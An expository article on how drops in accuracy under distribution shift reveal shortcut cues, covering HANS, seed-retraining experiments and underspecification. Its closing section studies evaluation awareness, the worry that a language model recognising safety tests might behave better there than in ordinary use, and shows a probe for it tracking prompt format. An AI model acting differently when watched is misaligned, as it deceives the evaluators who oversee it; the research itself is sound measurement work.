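# Sensitivity to distribution shift as evidence that a model has overfit to one picture of its inputs

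## The inference, its terms and its rival explanations

A machine-learning model is a program fitted to examples. To build one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, developers collect scans, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, on labelled scans kept out of training. This figure can overstate how well the model will work on scans from other sources. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that worked well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

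Cases like this suggest a general inference. If a model does well on the data its developers worked with but worse when the inputs change a little, it probably relies on some regularity of the original data that other inputs for the same task need not share. A regularity that a model relies on in this way is a narrow input assumption. The same reasoning applies to parts of larger systems, such as a probe (a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations) or a reward model (which scores another model's outputs during training). But other things can also lower a score on changed inputs, and the inference is only as good as the case against those explanations.

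### Distribution shift and cues

Development data are the data that developers use to train, tune and validate a model, plus any held-out data from the same source. The drop is accuracy on development data minus accuracy on the changed inputs, in percentage points. In a stress test, an experimenter evaluates the model on inputs picked to reveal what it relies on, whereas a held-out sample is random.

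The distribution of a dataset, P(x, y), describes how often each input x occurs with each label y. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, now more often called distribution shift, as any difference between P(x, y) in training and P(x, y) in testing. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x), a shift can change either factor. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same, for example when a hospital starts to see older patients but a given scan is as likely as before to be labelled positive for pneumonia. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, for example when the hospital adopts a stricter criterion for pneumonia and some scans that used to count as positive no longer do.

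Definitions of concept shift vary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only when P(x) stays fixed, and they set aside shifts that change both P(x) and P(y | x) as rarer and too hard to solve. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat such combined shifts as the normal case. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) applies the term to any change in P(y | x). This broader definition is more useful for interpreting real drops in performance, since an investigator can seldom guarantee that the input distribution stayed the same.

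A cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the development data but isn't what the label is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that must sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label, but a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. This cue comes from the world, while others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is a cue also depends on the task. If the task were to classify the photographs by habitat, the background would be the real feature and the bird's appearance would be the cue.

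Statistics alone cannot distinguish spurious cues from real features. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, counts an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* whenever P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data. The real feature also meets that condition, so someone has to specify what the task is about. *UNMASK* also distinguishes the cues present in a dataset from the possibly smaller set that a trained model exploits, so finding a cue in the data does not prove that a model uses it. A drop in performance under distribution shift is informative because cues are unstable. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain that these correlations are called "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

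### Why a random held-out sample misses a cue

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a model's average error on a held-out sample estimates its expected error on new cases if the sample is independent of the model, its cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. The estimate applies to that distribution, and broader conclusions need further assumptions, each with its own support. A cue that accompanies the label in the development data also accompanies it in about the same proportion in the held-out sample, so following the cue improves a model's score about equally on both.

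In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the category. At least three rules fit the original images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. More images with the same layout could not have distinguished these rules, however many were added. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general, arguing that a system that exploits regularities of the test is indistinguishable from one that has the mechanism the test is meant to measure.

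Geirhos and colleagues call the location rule a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that performs well on random held-out data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their scheme, only some of the rules that fit the training data also fit a random held-out sample, and of those, the intended solution carries over to shifted data while shortcuts do not. Taken literally, this definition makes the inference circular, because failure under shift is what makes a rule a shortcut and so cannot also be evidence for one. Steinmann and colleagues avoid this circularity by saying that a shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, and they treat a drop under shift as a possible sign of that.

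Training can produce such a rule because it ordinarily rewards agreement with the labels, and a cue may agree with them better than the real feature does. Steinmann and colleagues note that models tend towards shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue became easier to learn as its correlation with the label grew. Even when the cue and the real feature predict equally well, the same training procedure may return a model that uses either one. Researchers call such a procedure underspecified. The model's design also matters. A convolutional network would not have learned the location rule for stars and moons, because it processes a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in an image.

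### Two models and one cue

Suppose two models are candidates for a task with two possible labels. Model A follows a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of development cases. Model B detects the real feature with 90% accuracy, and its errors are independent of the cue. A later batch of inputs differs only in that the cue agrees with the label in just 60% of cases.

| Cases | Accuracy of model A (cue) | Accuracy of model B (real feature) |
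|---|---|---|
| All development cases | 95% | 90% |
| Development cases where cue and label agree | 100% | 90% |
| Development cases where cue and label disagree | 0% | 90% |
| All shifted cases | 60% | 90% |

A leads by five points on development data, so a developer who chooses by held-out accuracy will choose A. On the shifted inputs, A's accuracy drops 35 points and B's does not drop. A larger held-out sample would not have changed the choice, since it would only have measured the 95% more precisely.

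The held-out data still contain evidence of this failure. In a sample of 10,000 cases, about 500 have a cue that contradicts the label, and A gets all of them wrong. A developer who already suspected this cue could sort the cases by it and see the failure, but anyone else would see only the average. If the cue agreed with the label in every case, as location does in the star-and-moon images, even that developer would have no contradicting cases to find.

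Most real models probably lie somewhere between A and B. If a model follows the cue on a randomly chosen share *w* of inputs and the real feature on the rest, its accuracy drops by *w* × 35 points, so a model that follows the cue half the time drops 17.5 points. The size of the drop therefore depends on both how much the model relies on the cue and how far the cue has moved. If the agreement had fallen only to 90%, A would have dropped five points and matched B's accuracy. If the shift had left the cue unchanged, A's accuracy would not have dropped.

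If the real feature settles the label in this example, the right answer for any given input has not changed, so the shift is a covariate shift. It looks like concept shift if the input is reduced to the cue, because the cue's agreement with the label has fallen from 95% to 60%. Cai and colleagues allow for this in their method of analysing drops in performance, which can replace the full input with a summary, such as the features that a model computes. A large loss from a changed relation between label and summary may then mean that the model's features do not predict the label in a stable way.

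### How strongly a drop counts

Model A's drop has a known cause because the example stipulates one. An investigator who meets a drop in practice has to reason backwards, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for doing so. The central insight of the theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, is that data confirm a hypothesis when its truth makes them probable. How far they confirm it depends on how probable the same data would be if the hypothesis were false. With N for "the model holds a narrow input assumption" and D for "its accuracy drops on the shifted inputs", the theorem reads:

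P(N | D) = P(D | N) P(N) / [P(D | N) P(N) + P(D | not N) P(not N)]

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models hold a narrow assumption, a prior probability of 0.3, and that the test produces a drop in 80% of those models and 20% of the others. Then 240 of the 300 show a drop, as do 140 of the other 700. Of the 380 models that show a drop, 240 hold a narrow assumption, so the posterior probability is about 0.63. This is roughly double the prior, but inferring a narrow assumption from a drop would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

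If the test were improved so that only 5% of the models without a narrow assumption dropped, perhaps by matching the difficulty of the old and new inputs, the false alarms would fall from 140 to 35 and the posterior would rise to about 0.87. Catching more of the models with a narrow assumption would help much less. Even if all of them dropped, the posterior would reach only 0.68 with the false-alarm rate still at 20%. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a study of false positives in AI-assisted science, makes the general point that the probability of a result when the claim is false limits how strongly the result can support the claim. An investigator who wants stronger evidence from a drop should therefore put most of the effort into excluding other causes.

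The ceiling also falls when investigators try many tests and report only the one that worked. *Phantom Evidence* points out that this selection makes a positive result more likely when the claim is false. Suppose an investigator runs five independent stress tests, each with the original rates of 80% and 20%, and reports only that at least one produced a drop. A model without a narrow assumption now has a 67% chance of showing a drop on at least one test, and the posterior is about 0.39, hardly above the prior.

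The absence of a drop needs the same care. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have exposed a flaw. With the original rates, a model whose performance does not drop has a probability of about 0.10 of holding a narrow assumption, down from 0.3. But if the shift barely touches the relevant cue, so that models with a narrow assumption drop 25% of the time against 20% for the rest, passing the test lowers the probability only to 0.29. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, give a real example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Language models kept much of their accuracy on a familiar benchmark after every noun was removed, which the researchers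 attribute to remaining cues such as negation words.

### The rival explanations

The false-alarm rate of 20% stands for everything else that can make accuracy fall:

- The new inputs may be harder even for a model trained on them; *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, gives the example of wheat heads, which are harder to detect where they grow more densely.
- The score may be low by chance, although Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the 95% margin for a test set of 10,000 images at no more than about one point either way.
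- The development score may have been too high, because test items or close copies of them got into the training data (contamination) or because developers tuned their models repeatedly against the same test set (adaptive overfitting).
- The relation between input and label may have changed, so that concept shift turns answers that used to be right into errors.
- The new inputs may carry less information, as in the edited sentence pairs that, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note, human readers often found difficult or impossible to label.
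- Every model may lose a similar amount, in which case the drop says little about any one of them, though they may also all share a cue.

Concept shift deserves particular weight. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2024) that it was the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real shifts. There is also evidence for contamination. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which models scored higher on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent problems that had been held back. Unlike most of the other rivals, contamination raises the score on the original inputs and need not lower the score on the new ones, so a model can show a drop even if it does no worse on the new inputs than it otherwise would have.

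The size of a drop in accuracy does not identify its cause, even for Model B, which ignores the cue entirely. Suppose a new labelling rule reverses the right answer in 10% of cases, chosen without regard to B's mistakes. B is then right when it reads the feature correctly and the label stands (81% of cases) or when it misreads the feature and the label has flipped (1%), so its accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. Suppose instead that the labels stay the same but 20% of the new images are too blurred to show the real feature. B guesses on those and is right half the time, keeps its 90% accuracy on the rest, and again scores 82%. Collecting new labels and retraining would help with the changed rule but not with the blurred images. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, add that several such causes may act at once, so an investigator may have to work out how much each contributed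 to the drop.

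## Theory and retraining experiments: equal development scores, different models

Most rival explanations for a drop in score concern the data. An experimenter can hold the data constant by training the same model twice, changing only something arbitrary such as the order of the training examples, and then testing both copies on the same shifted inputs. If the copies score about the same on development data but very differently on the shifted inputs, the difficulty of those inputs alone cannot explain the gap. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues built a theory and a large set of experiments around this comparison in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

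### Many predictors with one development score

The theory starts from a set of candidate predictors, F, such as all the functions that a neural network can compute with different weights. A training pipeline returns one predictor f from F, usually by approximately minimising its risk, which is its expected loss on the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Developers then estimate the same risk on a random held-out sample. Let F\* be the set of predictors whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. A pipeline is underspecified if F\* contains many predictors that the pipeline could return.

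This is harmless while inputs keep coming from P, because all members of F\* do about equally well on them. It becomes a problem when members of F\* behave differently on other distributions. A developer can't use held-out risk to choose between them, so some incidental detail of training determines which one is used. Similarly, a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations has many exact solutions, and the one found depends on the solving method.

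### Early epidemic data and late forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with the standard SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The parameter β is the transmission rate, and D is the average time a person stays infectious. The researchers generated their data from these same equations, so the model's form was exactly right and only β and D had to be estimated. They fitted both to the infections observed early in the epidemic.

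At that stage nearly everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is about 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 1.2 per day and D is one day, and also if β is 0.25 per day and D is 20 days, so the two pairs fit the early curve equally well.

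They diverge later. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), at which point the infected share of the population is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). For the first pair, βD is 1.2 and the peak is about 1.5% of the population. For the second, βD is 5 and the peak is about 48%. D'Amour and colleagues also found parameters that fitted the observed infections identically but produced peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

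The model fails in the late phase because the early data could not test its value of D, not because the disease changed. To supply the missing evidence, epidemiologists constrain their models with separate data on how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

### A small shift aimed at one model

To study networks with many more parameters than the epidemic model's two, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer, f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. They draw the first-layer weights W at random, which is the arbitrary choice in this example, and keep them fixed, so training sets only θ. The correct answer is a linear function of the input, y = bᵀx. When the network has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly, and the pipeline takes the smallest.

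When the numbers of neurons, examples and input dimensions are all large, almost every W leads to the same development risk R. The resulting models are still very different functions. Write h₁ and h₂ for the errors of two models on the same input. The average squared difference between their predictions is

E[(h₁ − h₂)²] = 2R − 2E[h₁h₂]

Over a wide range of network sizes, this quantity was close to 2R, so E[h₁h₂] was near zero. The two models have the same average error, but their errors are nearly unrelated.

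The researchers then added one small fixed vector x₀ to every test input. To a good approximation, a model responds to such a shift like a linear function with some coefficient vector c, which depends on W. The correct answer moves by bᵀx₀ and the model's answer by cᵀx₀, so the risk becomes

R + ((b − c)ᵀx₀)²

They chose x₀ orthogonal to b, so the correct answers did not change, and pointed it along the component of one model's c that is orthogonal to b. That model's risk roughly tripled. A second model, with the same development risk but its own random W, was barely affected because the orthogonal component of its c pointed in a different direction.

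Building this shift requires knowing the target model's weights, and a natural shift might miss the weak direction altogether. The twin is no more robust in general, since another small shift would have the same effect on it. The result still shows that a model can have a sensitivity of its own that its development score doesn't reveal, and that passing a test on one shift is poor evidence that it will pass on another.

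### Structural and underspecified failure

A model may also rely on a cue because the best development score requires it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example, from Winkler and colleagues (2019), is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photograph, in which case a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored lower on the development data. In an underspecified failure, a predictor that ignored the cue would have scored just as well, but the pipeline happened to return one that relied on it.

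The earlier example of models A and B was structural. When the cue (95% accurate) and the real feature (90%) pointed to different labels, the cue was right about twice as often as the feature, so no way of combining them beats following the cue alone. Every well-trained copy would therefore end up like model A and lose 35 points on the shifted inputs. If the real feature were also 95% accurate, a copy could follow the cue, the feature or any random mixture of the two and still score 95%. After the shift, one copy might lose 35 points, another might lose none, and a third might lose an amount in between.

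Variation between retrained copies therefore distinguishes an underspecified failure from a structural one. A structural failure would produce a uniform drop, but so would most of the rival explanations. When the failure is underspecified, F\* already contains a better predictor, and a developer who finds a way to select it need not sacrifice development accuracy, whereas removing a structural dependence lowers that accuracy.

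### The retraining protocol

To look for this variation in practice, D'Amour and colleagues train the same pipeline several times and change one small thing, usually the random seed, a number that determines such choices as the initial weights and the order of the examples. They confirm that the copies have nearly equal development scores and then run them through stress tests of three types:

- A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as patients' skin type, and compares accuracy across the groups.
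- A shifted test measures average accuracy on a new distribution, which the experimenter makes by transforming the inputs or by collecting them in another way.
- A contrastive test works on single inputs, in matched sets, and checks whether a particular edit changes the output when it should not.

A spread in the results could still mislead, so they run three checks. They compare its size with the spread on development data or with known differences between model designs. They test whether development scores predict stress-test scores. If so, the copies were not really equivalent, and a developer could have picked the better one. Finally, they check whether the differences are systematic or within the noise of a finite test set.

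The main study in computer vision used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled by object. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and these reached 75.9% ± 0.11 on the ordinary test. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on about 300 million images. They then stress-tested the models on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the test photographs, and ObjectNet, which has new photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

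| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict which copies would do well on the corrupted images. The spread on ObjectNet was small but larger than chance would produce if errors fell at random among the copies (p = 0.002, against 0.203 on ImageNet itself). BiT, a bigger network trained on more data, was far more accurate throughout, but its copies varied less than the ResNet-50 copies under pixelation and more under low contrast.

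These figures also limit how much underspecification can explain. The average ResNet-50 lost about 56 points under pixelation, and a copy one standard deviation better than average still lost about 54, so nearly all of the drop is common to the copies. Pixelation may remove detail that any classifier needs, or all 50 copies may rely on the same fragile detail, and retraining cannot distinguish between these explanations.

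### Medical and genetic models

The medical experiments are smaller but closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting point of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, even after accounting for the smaller number of images from the new camera type (p = 0.007). Two copies whose probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

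A stratified test of ten skin-condition classifiers gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but for three of the four types examined, the excess was consistent with sampling noise. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is not strong evidence given four comparisons.

The genetic study shows that underspecification is not limited to neural networks. A polygenic risk score is a weighted sum of genetic variants that predicts a trait, here pressure inside the eye. Many variants occur in strongly correlated clusters, and a score needs only one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues found 129 clusters and built 1,000 scores, each with a different set of representatives, using data on 82,309 British participants in the UK Biobank. All the scores did about equally well on other British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants whom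 the researchers classed as non-British by genetic distance, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. Representatives chosen by a standard tool had a slight advantage on the British test set but none on the other. A variant that doesn't affect eye pressure can still predict it if it is usually inherited with one that does, but the two may not be inherited together in people of other ancestry.

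The scores performed so similarly on the British test set that their order there must partly reflect which people happened to be in it, and this noise lowers the correlation. Even so, the British results give a developer little help in choosing a score for other patients.

In the last medical case, the researchers already suspected that the time of day was a misleading cue. The model predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, and doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test for creatinine. Hospitals run this test mostly in routine morning rounds and at other hours mainly for patients who need watching. The injury is about equally common at all times of day, but it was present in 9.2% of patients tested in the evening and 6.2% of those tested in the early morning. Fifteen copies of the model, trained with five seeds for each of three network designs, had similar development scores.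 When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed unrelated blood tests, performance fell slightly and varied more between copies.

The average hid larger differences. In one pair of copies that differed only in seed, moving early-morning records to the evening made one copy withdraw 1,700 warnings and the other 1,663, but only 646 warnings were withdrawn by both. The researchers then trained a copy without the time of day. It scored 0.368 on the development measure, against 0.346 to 0.366 for the copies that had it, as one would expect if the failure came from underspecification. Yet the time could still be recovered from this copy's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other features in the records carry the same information. Deleting a cue therefore does not guarantee that a model stops using it.

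### HANS and the hundred BERTs

The best-known retraining result comes from natural language inference, where a model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large set of such pairs, were using three rules of thumb. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". The subsequence heuristic requires the words to be adjacent in the premise, and the constituent heuristic requires them to form a grammatical unit.

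These rules fit most of the training examples they apply to. Among MNLI pairs to which lexical overlap applies, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut and still rely on lexical overlap.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set in which following the heuristics leads to predictable errors. It has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and 1,000 pairs generated from each template. The pairs use only plausible combinations of nouns and verbs, and only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant constructions. Four models, including the language model BERT, were almost always right where the heuristics were right, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the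 heuristics were wrong.

That second figure is stronger evidence than an ordinary drop in accuracy. With two possible answers, a model that simply couldn't handle the sentences would be right about half the time by chance. A model that scores near zero must be relying on a cue that consistently leads to the wrong answer. The unfamiliar style of the templates can't explain the result either, since the models did well on templates of the same style where the heuristics gave the right answer.

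McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then asked whether this was a property of BERT or of one training run. They fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Noise from a test of 1,000 pairs accounts for only one or two points of that range. Every copy was also at least 93% accurate on the overlap pairs where entailment was correct, so a general tendency to reject entailment does not explain the better scores.

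According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) later showed that the copies that used syntax and the copies that treated sentences as bags of words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. MNLI accuracy is about the same in both basins.

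McCoy and colleagues had started every copy of BERT from the same pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues varied those weights too, pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. MNLI accuracy again stayed within about a point, HANS accuracy varied widely, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.07. Some of the variation came from the pretraining seed, so when a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the result depends partly on the seed used to pretrain it.

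They also ran a contrastive test on 100 copies fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the ratings and the real share of women in each profession was about 0.3 in some copies and 0.7 in others, and it had little to do with how well the copy did its task. Matched sentences like these can identify the cue on which copies differ, while a spread in average accuracy shows only that they differ.

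### Later repeats on language models

These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, when the largest BERT had 340 million parameters. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports a very similar experiment on a more recent system, Granite-Speech-2B, which joins a language model of about two billion parameters to a speech encoder. The researchers adapted it to 460 hours of clean recordings of people reading aloud and measured word error rate, roughly the percentage of words transcribed wrongly. Across six copies trained with different random seeds, the error rate varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same source and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The copy with the lowest error on the first was the worst on the second, though the copies differed so little on the first that their ranking there means very little.

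The design tests whether copies vary more simply because a test is harder. Relative to average error, the variation between seeds was 1.1% on easy recordings from the original source, 4.7% on hard ones from the same source and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty accounts for some of the increase, but the change of source adds much more. Three copies of a version with an eight-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.06 points on recordings from the original source and 2.66 points on recordings from elsewhere.

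Every copy started from identical released weights, so the seed could act only through the order of the data and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Most of the variation remained without dropout, so data order is the likely cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers. More varied training speech seems to help. With 960 hours that included harder recordings, changing the seed had a larger effect than deliberately changing the degree of audio compression on only 6 of 30 measures of fairness between groups of speakers, down from 23. But the variation grew when the training data went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings.

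Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used a much more artificial task, which let them look for the cause inside the model. They pretrained 278 small language models, identical except for seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The data identified each city by a code and never included its coordinates. Yang and Park then trained each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities, using only examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere.

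The median copy reached 89% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the copies' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Loss had some predictive value, with a correlation of −0.41, but only two of the 27 copies with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well.

Yang and Park next changed the copies' internal maps of the cities directly. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Training two poor copies to reproduce a good copy's internal activations raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce its outputs left their accuracy at 7%, even though their answers on the pretraining text came to agree with the good copy's more often. These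 copies differed in how they represented the cities, which mattered little on ordinary text. A similar transfer worked in two real language models of 160 and 410 million parameters.

Other results suggest that pretraining is steadier than this. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs at five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy was largely stable across seeds, apart from two outliers whose training had visibly gone wrong. But agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmarks were also ordinary ones, not stress tests, so underspecification would predict stable averages on them. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) report that the predictions of larger models converged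 again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Scale may therefore reduce the problem, though the speech results show that the problem persists at a few billion parameters.

Reward models vary as well. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models, trained independently on the same data, that gave substantially different scores to identical responses. Some models gave higher scores overall, but that did not fully explain the differences. A lab that trains a single reward model and optimises another system against it will not see this disagreement.

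### Noise, and copies that agree

A spread in scores is evidence that models differ only if it exceeds what a finite test set produces by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs of the smaller model, but the estimated variation in true error was only 0.21 points; the rest came from which examples were in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread came from real differences between runs. Small spreads on small tests, like those for some of the skin types, may not reflect real differences.

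The opposite mistake is to assume that copies that agree are sound. D'Amour and colleagues describe their protocol as a conservative indicator, because changing the seed explores only a small part of F\*. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 copies, about 5%, reached 30% accuracy on the mixed questions. A developer who trained ten copies would have had about a 57% chance of getting none that did, and might have concluded that the method could not learn the task.

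Agreement among copies does not rule out a narrow assumption that they all share. HANS includes passive sentences, in which "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERTs varied greatly on swapped subjects and objects, but all scored between 0% and 4% on these passives. Under the protocol, such uniform scores give no sign of underspecification, but accuracy this far below chance is strong evidence that every copy followed the overlap heuristic.

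More seeds would not have exposed this, because every copy had learned from the same examples. When McCoy and colleagues changed the examples by adding HANS-like sentences to the training set, BERT's failures became less severe. BERT could therefore learn at least some of the distinctions that HANS tests, but MNLI had provided too little training signal for them.

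## Experiments that separate the cue from the concept

Every copy of BERT followed the same cue, which HANS could expose because it included sentences where the cue gave the wrong answer. A crossed, or factorial, design makes this approach systematic. The experimenter varies the suspected cue and the target concept independently, so that every combination occurs, and checks which of the two the output follows.

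If a cue and a concept can each be present or absent, there are four kinds of input. Development data often contain only the two in which cue and concept agree. On the other two, a rule that follows the cue and a rule that follows the concept give opposite answers. A contrastive stress test changes the cue and checks that the output stays the same, so a model that always gave the same output would pass. The crossed design also changes the concept while the cue stays fixed, and that model would fail this part because the output should change.

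### A probe for evaluation prompts

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test might behave better there than elsewhere. To look for this ability inside a model, researchers record its activations on benchmark questions and on chat messages, then train a probe to separate the two. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with a list of lettered options, and a probe could score well by detecting the layout.

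Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, combined each prompt format (benchmark or casual) with each context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of exchanges between users and chatbots. To make deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

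The probe was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. Devbunova trained it in the usual way, on 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chat messages. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probe labelled as evaluation.

| Format | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 98.8% (benchmark questions) | 94.5% (rewritten chat messages) |
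| Casual | 0.0% (first lines of MuTual dialogues) | 0.0% (chat messages) |

Changing the format while keeping the context moved the percentage by 98.8 points for evaluation prompts and 94.5 points for deployment prompts. Changing the context while keeping the format moved it by 4.3 points in benchmark format and not at all in casual format. The probe's output therefore depended almost entirely on the format. Results at other layers were nearly the same.

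The probe correctly classified almost all prompts of the two kinds it had trained on, but only 5.5% and 0% of the other two kinds. As with HANS, accuracy this far below chance suggests that the probe relied on a cue. It also erred in opposite directions on the two new kinds, so a general tendency to call unfamiliar prompts "evaluation", or to call them "deployment", cannot explain both results.

### What counts as format

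Benchmark questions differ from chat messages in more than layout, and Devbunova checked several other differences, including length. The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chat messages from each band, so length could not help the probe during training. Devbunova did not match the other two kinds of prompt for length, and the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter. This matters less because the probe was trained on length-matched data.

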